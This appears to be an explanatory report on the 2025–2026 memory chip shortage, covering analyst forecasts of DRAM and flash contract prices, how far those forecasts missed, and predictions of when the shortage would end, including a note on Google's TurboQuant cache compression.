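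### How analysts forecast memory prices

Contract talks are private, so there is no public price list. TrendForce and Counterpoint ask memory makers and their customers about the talks, then estimate the final prices. TrendForce forecasts prices separately for different kinds of DRAM and flash, as its *2Q26 Memory Price Forecast* (2026) shows. It completed its first-quarter forecast on December 30, 2025, according to its *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026).

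At the start of February, many customers had not yet agreed on first-quarter prices. Most American phone brands had begun settling their contracts late in 2025, but Chinese phone makers were still completing contracts for the previous quarter. TrendForce expected their first-quarter talks to make significant progress only toward the end of February. *Memory Price Tracker Feb 2026* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) reported that memory makers were delaying talks until after the Lunar New Year holiday in mid-February because they expected to get higher prices. After the holiday, they introduced "compensation prices" (Hwang, 2026, *Memory Price Tracker Mar 2026*), probably to make up for earlier contracts that had turned out too cheap.

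The public summaries give a range for each product group but omit the number of contracts the analysts asked about and each product's weight in the average. Contract prices also exclude what buyers pay elsewhere when they cannot get enough memory under contract. If a phone maker gets 60% of the memory it needs at the contract price and buys the rest from a distributor at twice that price, its average cost is 40% above the contract price.

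### What the forecasts covered

In January, CNBC quoted a lower TrendForce figure, a 50–55% rise in average DRAM prices. Counterpoint expected memory prices to rise 40–50%, according to GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soared up to 50% in Q4 due to AI demand* (2026).

| Forecast rise in the first quarter of 2026 | Made in January | Made in February |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, conventional DRAM | 55–60% | 90–95% |
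| TrendForce, server DRAM | over 60% | about 90% |
| TrendForce, average DRAM | 50–55% | 80–85% |
| TrendForce, flash | 33–38% | 55–60% |
| Counterpoint, memory | 40–50% | – |

TrendForce's 50–55% and 55–60% do not contradict each other. The lower figure probably includes HBM, as the 80–85% in February did. Makers set most HBM prices once a year, so HBM holds the average down when other prices jump. Suppose conventional DRAM rises 95% and HBM stays the same:

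- If HBM is 20% of sales, the average price rises by 76%.
- If HBM is 40% of sales, the average price rises by 57%.

SK Hynix's DRAM revenue rose 62.5% in the first quarter of 2026, while Samsung's rose 93.4%. TrendForce said falling HBM contract prices were one reason SK Hynix's average price rose less. HBM made up about 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025.

Average price rises also differ between kinds of conventional DRAM. For the second quarter, TrendForce forecast a rise of 58–63% for conventional DRAM as a whole, but only 45–50% for the consumer DRAM used in products such as TVs and routers (*Limited Capacity and Order Shifts Drive March Consumer DRAM Price Surge*, 2026). Counterpoint's forecast of 40–50% may include flash, whose price had risen less than DRAM's in late 2025, so it was not necessarily more cautious than TrendForce's. The fairest test is to compare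 each firm's forecast with its own later figures.

News reports also differed on how much memory prices had already risen. Reuters reported Counterpoint's estimate that they had risen 50% over the previous year, but Mims gave the same 50% for the last quarter of 2025 alone. The quarterly figure is much more likely to be right, because Counterpoint's price for a 64-gigabyte server module rose 76% in that quarter, from $255 to $450.

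### Why TrendForce raised its forecast

TrendForce began raising its forecasts before the formal revision. By January 23 it expected flash prices to rise 55–60% and DRAM prices more than 60%, with some products nearly doubling in price, according to SemiMedia's *Global memory revenue set to jump in 2026 on AI demand* (2026). On February 2 it raised the DRAM forecast to 90–95% and warned that further increases were possible.

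The main reason given for the higher forecast was that AI and data center demand had worsened the shortage and given memory makers more power over prices. In January, cloud companies and server makers in North America and China were still negotiating yearly DRAM agreements and competing for the same limited supply. Cloud companies' SSD orders also pushed up the flash forecast.

PC demand was the clearest change from the first forecast. On January 5 TrendForce expected demand to grow more slowly because laptop shipments would weaken and some models would have less memory. By February it was forecasting that PC DRAM prices would more than double, because PC shipments in late 2025 had been unexpectedly strong. Shipments in the first quarter rose about 3% from a year earlier to 63.3 million PCs, according to Counterpoint figures cited in Tech4Gamers' *Even Entry-Level Memory Sees A Brutal 110%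 And SSDs 147% Price Hike* (2026).

The memory makers' opening demands were closer to final prices than the January 5 forecast was, but prices rose by even more than the 60–70% the makers reportedly wanted from cloud companies.

### How close the forecasts came

By February 5, Counterpoint Research had found that memory prices were already 80–90% higher than in the previous quarter, about twice the increase it had forecast in January. Its *Memory Prices Surge Up to 90% From Q4 2025* (2026) also put the price of a 64-gigabyte server module at over $900. In January the firm had expected $700 by March.

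The last column below shows how much higher the price was than forecast, using the middle of each range.

| Forecast | Predicted | Later figure | Price above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, conventional DRAM, January 5 | 55–60% | 93–98% | 24% |
| TrendForce, conventional DRAM, February 2 | 90–95% | 93–98% | 2% |
| Counterpoint, memory, January | 40–50% | 80–90% by February 5 | 28% |
| Counterpoint, 64 GB server module, January | $700 | over $900 | at least 29% |

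A PC maker that based its budget on TrendForce's January forecast would have set aside far too little for memory. If the memory in a laptop cost $50 in the fourth quarter, the company would have budgeted about $79 for the first quarter but paid $98, a shortfall of about $19 million on a million laptops.

TrendForce's forecast of "more than 60%" for server DRAM was correct, since the server module Counterpoint tracks doubled in price. But the forecast had no upper limit, so it was of little help to buyers setting a budget. The February figure of about 90% was much more useful.

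The flash forecasts were probably too low even after the revision. Counterpoint found that flash prices had also risen 80–90% by early February, while TrendForce had forecast 55–60%. Counterpoint later put the first-quarter increase for a basic 1-terabyte SSD at 147%, Tech4Gamers reported. In January, TrendForce had forecast an increase of at least 40% for PC drives. The two firms track different selections of products, so the exact size of the error is uncertain.

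Revenue is a useful check on the DRAM figures because it does not depend on analysts asking buyers about prices. TrendForce found that DRAM revenue rose 81% in the first quarter. Counterpoint found 80%, according to TelecomLive's *Global DRAM revenue surges 80% sequentially in 1Q26, nears $100 bn milestone* (2026). If makers shipped about as many bits as in the previous quarter, the average DRAM price, including HBM, rose about 80%, close to TrendForce's February forecast for that average.

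TechInsights underestimated prices as well. In April, its report *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) said that average DRAM prices in the first quarter had passed the highest scenario the firm had modeled. It put the largest increases at nearly 100% in a year. Other firms found increases of that size in a single quarter, so "year" may be a mistake.

The errors look larger over half a year because price rises compound. TrendForce put the increase in conventional DRAM prices at 45–50% for the last quarter of 2025. The first quarter's price, as a multiple of the price two quarters earlier, was therefore:

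- 2.2 to 2.4 times by the January forecast (1.45 × 1.55 to 1.50 × 1.60)
- 2.8 to 2.9 times by the February forecast (1.45 × 1.90 to 1.50 × 1.95)
- 2.8 to 3.0 times by the final figures (1.45 × 1.93 to 1.50 × 1.98)

TrendForce had also underestimated the previous quarter's price increase. Even its raised autumn forecast of 18–23% was less than half the actual increase. Forecasters may have found it hard to believe that prices would rise so much faster than in earlier shortages. TrendForce said the first-quarter increases in server and phone DRAM prices would be the largest on record.

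January's forecasts for the whole year were even further off. TrendForce expected DRAM revenue of $404.3 billion in 2026, according to SemiMedia, but makers took in $444 billion in the first nine months. If fourth-quarter shipments stay level and prices rise as TrendForce now expects, the year's total will be about $670 billion, two thirds more than the January forecast. TrendForce also expected flash revenue of $147.3 billion for the year, but flash makers took in about $100 billion in the third quarter.

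### Prices during the rest of 2026

Counterpoint's January forecast of a roughly 20% rise in the second quarter was much too low. At the end of March, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast increases of 58–63% for conventional DRAM and 70–75% for flash. Memory makers were raising prices faster for products that had become relatively cheap, which TrendForce called "catch-up pricing". Cloud companies were willing to pay more, and other customers had to do the same to get supplies.

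The table combines TrendForce's figures for conventional DRAM, with the price in the third quarter of 2025 set at 100.

| Quarter | Rise from previous quarter | Price level |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 45–50% | 145–150 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 93–98% | 280–297 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 58–63% (forecast) | 442–484 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 13–18% (estimate) | 500–571 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 10–15% (forecast) | 550–657 |

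The second-quarter forecast appears to have been about right. TrendForce repeated it on June 1, two thirds of the way through the quarter, and DRAM revenue rose 59.5% that quarter.

The third-quarter estimate, from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), may be too low. The article also gives TrendForce's estimate of 8–13% for conventional DRAM and HBM together. But that quarter's revenue and shipments imply that the average price rose by about 20%. TechRadar cited Barclays data showing three-month increases of 20% for DDR5 and 24% for DDR4.

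TrendForce expected slower increases in the fourth quarter partly because PC and phone makers were nearing the limit of what they could pay, Evertiq reported. It forecast a rise of 15–20% for conventional DRAM and HBM together, more than for conventional DRAM alone, so HBM was no longer holding down the average increase.

The contract price of a single 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Fortune figures that TechRadar cited. This 5.5-fold increase is within the 5.0- to 5.7-fold range that TrendForce's figures imply for the third quarter.

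In September, the 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs cost $3.25 per gigabit, more than the newer DDR5 chip at $3.00. The DDR4 price was still setting records in November, but its monthly increase had slowed to 1.8%, compared with 50% in July 2025, according to Eastmoney's *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌！存储超级周期见顶之争升温* (2026).

Reports disagree about how long the DDR4 price had been rising. Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*, counted October as the 19th monthly increase in a row, while Ehsan counted November as the eighth. The counts would be consistent if the price stayed the same in March 2026 and Rojas still counted that month.

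Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026) reports that another DRAM price, tracked by Japan's Nikkei newspaper, had set a record for ten months in a row and more than doubled since the end of 2025. This increase is smaller than TrendForce's figures imply, but it is measured from December, when prices had already been rising for several months. Some buyers, including Chinese companies, had begun to postpone purchases because memory was so expensive.

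### Did memory prices rise by 1,000%?

In January, Tobey Gonnerman of the chip distributor Fusion Worldwide described a 1,000% price increase in two quarters. That figure applied only to some products, while conventional DRAM contract prices had roughly tripled.

| Product | Period | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 64 GB server module, contract price | third quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | over 250% |
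| 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, contract price | October 2025 to September 2026 | about 450% |
| 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, spot price | August 2025 to November 2026 | about 910% |
| 128-gigabit flash chip, contract price | January 2025 to September 2026 | about 1,300% |

Only the price of the flash chip, an old type used in memory cards, rose by more than 1,000%, and that took much longer than two quarters. The DDR5 spot price had risen by almost as much by November 2026, but that took 15 months.

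A price has to more than triple each quarter, on average, to rise 1,000% in two quarters. That could have happened to a few scarce parts on the spot market, but contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 180–197% over the two quarters to March 2026, less than a fifth as much.

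## How long was the shortage expected to last?

In January 2026, people in the chip industry expected the memory shortage to end anywhere from that spring to 2028. By December, only the earliest of these predictions, from AMD, had clearly failed. At that point, TrendForce expected flash prices to begin falling early in 2027 and DRAM prices about a year later.

Forecasters mean different things by the "end" of the shortage. Prices can stop rising while buyers still can't get enough memory, and prices can fall for a year and still be far above their old level.

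### The January predictions

| Who | When they expected it to end | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| David McAfee, AMD | prices settle within three to six months | none |
| Manish Bhatia, Micron | after 2026 | AI demand, with HBM using up capacity |
| Pei-Ing Lee, Nanya | after the first half of 2027 | demand from AI and ordinary servers |
| Sassine Ghazi, Synopsys | after 2027 | new capacity takes at least two years |
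| Avril Wu, TrendForce | no meaningful new supply until 2028 | factories then running dated from before the AI boom |

Engadget reported that McAfee made the prediction in a group interview at CES and did not explain it. AMD had an interest in reassuring people who build PCs, because they can't use a processor without memory. Conventional DRAM contract prices then almost doubled in the first quarter, rose by roughly 60% in the second and were still rising in December.

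Micron and Nanya both sell DRAM, and customers who expect a long shortage are more willing to sign long contracts. Nanya's forecast appears in a DigiTimes summary shared by NewMaxx (2026), *Nanya expects memory shortage through 1H27 amid surging demand*, which also mentions that customers were overbooking. This weakens the forecast a little, since some of the demand behind it was not real. Micron's forecast of at least one year had almost come true by early December.

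Synopsys sells software for designing chips, so it gains less directly from expensive memory. *AI Is Eating World's Memory* (Lahiri, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Ghazi, calling the period "a golden time for the memory companies". Ghazi and Wu had the best arguments, because both reasoned from how long factories take to build. Wu told Mims that the wafers being made in January came from investments three or four years earlier. Counterpoint's MS Hwang was more careful and said it was hard to judge prices beyond mid-2027.

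In September 2025, TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices to peak late that year and decline from early 2026, as new manufacturing processes increased output. The firm was right that output would grow but badly underestimated demand, which is a reason for caution about its later forecasts.

### How the dates moved during 2026

Between March and July, forecasts of how long the shortage would last grew longer. In March, SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said it would last until 2030 and that wafer supply was 20% below demand. The consulting firm Kearney also expected it to last until at least 2030. In July, the chairman of Adata, a Taiwanese memory module maker, said it could last another decade (Udinmwen, 2026, *Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist*).

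The prediction of a ten-year shortage is hard to believe. A new fab takes about three years to build, so the industry could complete three rounds of construction in ten years, and demand would have to grow faster than the supply added by each one. Module makers also profit when the chips they have in stock become more expensive.

By autumn, memory makers expected supply to stay tight into at least 2028. Samsung said in October that the shortage would continue through 2028. SK Hynix said its DRAM and HBM were practically sold out through 2029, but 권 explains that this included contracts still under negotiation. Signed agreements covered just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. *强劲的2027、审慎的2028* (张, 2026) reports that Micron had sold 75% of its 2027 output and expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

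Sales that far ahead do not prove memory will be scarce in 2029. Because many of the contracts let the price change, a customer can sign one as insurance without believing the shortage will last.

On November 22, however, Goldman Sachs predicted that 2027 might bring the tightest DRAM supply in 15 years, but that the market would be close to balance in 2028. *반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들* (김, 2026) reports that the bank put the shortage at 5.1% of demand in 2027 and 1.2% in 2028. Earlier that month, Morgan Stanley had warned that new fabs would start up from late 2027 and reduce memory makers' profits from 2028.

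TrendForce also came to expect an earlier end to the flash shortage. In the spring, it thought significant new flash capacity was unlikely until late 2027 or 2028, according to TweakTown's *DRAM prices to increase by up to 63% in Q2*. By November, TrendForce was forecasting a surplus in 2027.

### The outlook at the start of December 2026

On November 25 TrendForce lowered its 2027 revenue forecasts to $1.15 trillion for DRAM and $419.3 billion for flash, still 69% and 29% more than in 2026. It did so mainly because some Chinese cloud companies had reduced their orders for 2027. They began cutting orders for server DRAM at the start of the fourth quarter and for enterprise SSDs about the middle of it, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026). North American buyers made up for the lost DRAM orders but not the lost SSD orders.

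TrendForce still expected DRAM to be short throughout 2027, with each price rise smaller than the last. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reported the quarterly figures for conventional DRAM that TrendForce had given at an event in Seoul on November 18. The last column below sets the price in the fourth quarter of 2026 at 100.

| Quarter of 2027 | Rise from previous quarter | Price level |
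|---|---|---|
| First | 5–10% | 105–110 |
| Second | 3–8% | 108–119 |
| Third | 0–5% | 108–125 |
| Fourth | 0–5% | 108–131 |

So a PC maker could be paying up to 31% more for memory at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026.

On November 27 TrendForce published two scenarios for DRAM prices. In its main scenario, conventional DRAM prices may stop rising in the second half of 2027, and contract prices for every kind of DRAM fall from the first quarter of 2028. This assumes that output keeps growing strongly while growth in server shipments slows. In the scenario that is pessimistic for memory makers, server companies cut their purchases further, everyone in the supply chain reduces their stocks, and conventional DRAM prices start to fall in the last quarter of 2027, with larger falls in 2028 than in the main scenario.

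*삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026) reported that TrendForce expected flash contract prices to stay flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, and prices for all types of flash to fall from the second quarter. Makers planned to increase their capital spending on flash by 26.7% in 2027, to $29.9 billion, and to ship more chips with extra layers or four bits per cell. TrendForce thought this would raise the number of bits by 25–30%. Since it expected revenue to grow by 29%, the average price per bit would be about the same in 2027 as in 2026, with prices falling during the year from a level far above that of early 2026.

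Analysts expected DRAM to remain expensive in 2028. Goldman expected the average price of conventional DRAM to rise 32% in 2027 and fall 19% in 2028, which would leave it 7% higher than in 2026 (1.32 × 0.81 ≈ 1.07). Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, thought the price would most likely halve, from a peak of $16 per gigabyte in 2027 to $8, according to TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028*. That would still be more than three times the usual price before the shortage, $1.60 to $2.40. TechRadar also mentioned "pre-AI pricing" and a fall of up to 75% in an extreme case, but even that fall would leave memory at $4 per gigabyte, well above the usual price before the shortage.

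Counterpoint expected small increases until the first quarter of 2027 and stable prices from around the middle of the year. This is close to TrendForce's view, since a predicted rise of 0–5% a quarter could easily turn out to be zero.

Reports from suppliers' customers sounded much worse. In September, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) reported that the shortage would worsen in 2027 as makers signed more long-term agreements. In October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters.

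This more likely describes the supply left for buyers without long-term agreements; it is very unlikely to mean total production, which was still growing. If such agreements rise from 50% to 70% of a maker's output, the remainder drops from 50% to 30%, a fall of 40%. A module maker could therefore lose almost half its supply while global DRAM output grows.

### New factories

The most predictable way for the shortage to end is for supply to outgrow demand for long enough. By Goldman's figures, makers would meet 94.9% of demand in 2027 and 98.8% in 2028, so supply would have to rise by about 4% relative to demand (0.988 ÷ 0.949 ≈ 1.04). If demand grew by 20%, supply would need to grow by about 25%.

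Much of the difference could come from China. Goldman assumed that CXMT would increase its output by 48% in 2026, 36% in 2027 and 32% in 2028. If CXMT made 8% of the world's DRAM in 2025 and world output grows by 20% a year, its share would reach about 11% in 2027. CXMT was too small to make much difference in January 2026, but with an 11% share, growth of 32% in 2028 would add between 3% and 4% to world supply.

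HBM could delay the relief, because it takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM. TrendForce expected HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, compared with an average of $1.90 for all DRAM in the third quarter of 2026. At the upper end of that range, makers would again earn almost as much from a wafer of HBM as from a wafer of conventional DRAM, so they would have less reason to keep their wafers for PCs and ordinary servers.

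### Lower spending on AI

A cut in AI spending could end the shortage much sooner than a new fab could, because a cloud company can cancel an order in a day. The cut would not have to be large, since a 5.1% drop in demand would be enough if the shortage is 5.1% of demand.

In late November TrendForce named several reasons companies were becoming more cautious. The result of the US midterm elections might affect how quickly data centers get built, and Nvidia might change how it helps finance "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI. 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) reports that companies in the supply chain had been reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028 since early in the fourth quarter. The US Commerce Department had also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to data centers that provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Without those chips,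 a data center doesn't need the memory that goes with them.

Kim Yong-kwan, a president in Samsung's chip division, played down the danger from neoclouds, telling a Morgan Stanley conference on November 18 that they were only about 8% of the market. But if they also buy 8% of the memory, losing two thirds of their orders would close the gap that Goldman expects in 2027. A few days later, Elon Musk warned that delays in starting up data centers could leave the AI industry needing hundreds of billions of dollars in extra working capital.

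Goldman calculated that investors had already priced Samsung and SK Hynix shares as if cloud companies' capital spending would not grow in 2028 and memory prices would be 40% below Goldman's earlier forecast. It lowered its target prices for both shares but still recommended buying them.

### A collapse in orders

Buyers stop double-ordering when they no longer worry about supply, and using up their stockpiles then reduces orders further. A phone maker that cuts its memory stock from three months' supply to two can buy a third less memory for one quarter without making fewer phones. If phone and PC makers account for 30% of DRAM demand and all of them do this at once, total demand falls by 10% that quarter. The effect is temporary, but falling prices give buyers a reason to wait, which can keep orders low for longer.

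The take-or-pay contracts signed in 2026 make a general collapse less likely. Micron had 26 such agreements by November, with $32 billion in advance payments and other financial commitments, and its chief executive said customers would not break them lightly. Goldman estimated that conventional DRAM prices would have to fall 32–54% below its forecast before customers would gain by breaking their contracts.

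The contracts could make prices swing more for everyone else, though. If they cover 70% of output and demand falls by 10%, the whole drop comes out of the other 30%, where sales fall by a third. The Chinese cloud companies provided an early example when they cut only the DRAM they had planned to buy outside their long-term agreements.

### TurboQuant and other ways to use less memory

On March 24, 2026, Google presented TurboQuant, a method for compressing the key-value cache that a language model keeps for each conversation. Shares in Micron, Sandisk, Western Digital and Seagate fell amid speculation that AI would need less memory.

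TurboQuant rounds the numbers in the cache so that each takes up fewer bits. It first applies a random rotation to each list of numbers, which spreads out unusually large values so that the rounding introduces less error. Operators can add it to an existing model without retraining. Its claimed benefits were a sixfold saving in memory and speeds up to eight times as high in tests on Nvidia's H100 GPUs. The same method can shrink the indexes that search engines use to find texts with similar meanings.

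Shrinking the cache to a sixth of its size does not cut a data center's memory needs to a sixth. The table uses the 70-billion-weight model described earlier, with conversations of 131,072 tokens.

| | Without compression | With a cache one sixth the size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 140 GB | 140 GB |
| Weights and one conversation | 183 GB | 147 GB |
| Weights and 32 conversations | 1,514 GB | 369 GB |

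The saving is only 20% with one conversation but 76% with 32, enough for the operator to hold everything on two Rubin GPUs instead of six. But many operators already compress their caches. If they use 8 bits for each number instead of 16, TurboQuant's sixfold reduction from 16 bits becomes only a threefold reduction. TurboQuant also does not reduce the need for the ordinary server memory used by databases, web browsers and AI agents' programs.

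Shares in the hard drive makers Seagate and Western Digital fell, which is odd because data centers do not keep active caches on hard drives. Investors were probably reacting to the general idea that AI might need less hardware.

Using memory more efficiently can raise the total demand for it. The memory that once held 32 conversations can now hold 192, so each one costs less. The operator can then lower prices, allow longer conversations or serve customers it previously had to turn away. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a 19th-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Here, demand for cache memory would rise only if use grew more than sixfold. Even the fourfold growth that TrendForce reported among the heaviest business users would leave demand lower than it was before the efficiency gain.

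DRAM prices rose by about 60% in the quarter after the announcement, so TurboQuant brought no quick relief. The rise doesn't prove that TurboQuant increased demand, since most operators would have needed longer than a quarter to adopt it.

A simpler way for device makers to save memory is to put less of it in each product. 金融界's *TrendForce：DRAM仍供不应求 NAND最早明年Q1开始降价* (2026) lists further cuts of this kind among the factors that could decide how the market develops in 2027. Buyers may not see the saving as a lower price. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) gives the example of a laptop that costs the same as last year but has a 512-gigabyte SSD instead of 1 terabyte.

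### How to tell that the shortage is ending

The best sign that the shortage is ending would be two straight quarters of falling contract prices for server DRAM, while memory makers' inventories rise back to normal (10 to 12 weeks of supply at Samsung). Server DRAM matters most because cloud companies have been buying the memory that other customers give up, and as long as they do, canceled orders won't ease the shortage.

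Retail prices are a poor guide to how long the shortage will last. In the spring of 2026, retail prices for DDR5 modules fell sharply in the United States, Europe and China while contract prices held steady, according to TrendForce figures in PC Gamer's *Trendforce says DDR5 RAM kit prices have fallen 'sharply'*. Contract prices then rose again. Home users buy a small part of the world's memory, and many had probably just refused to pay so much.

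Spot prices are more useful, particularly when compared with contract prices. Once the spot price drops below the contract price, large customers can buy for less on the spot market, which gives them a strong argument for a lower contract price.

DRAM spot prices had not fallen to contract levels by the end of November 2026. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip had a spot price of $42.71 and a contract price of $28.00, so the spot price would have had to fall by about a third to match. It had fallen 0.95% since the previous count, and the price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip had fallen 0.71%. Flash was further along, since its spot price had already been falling for weeks.
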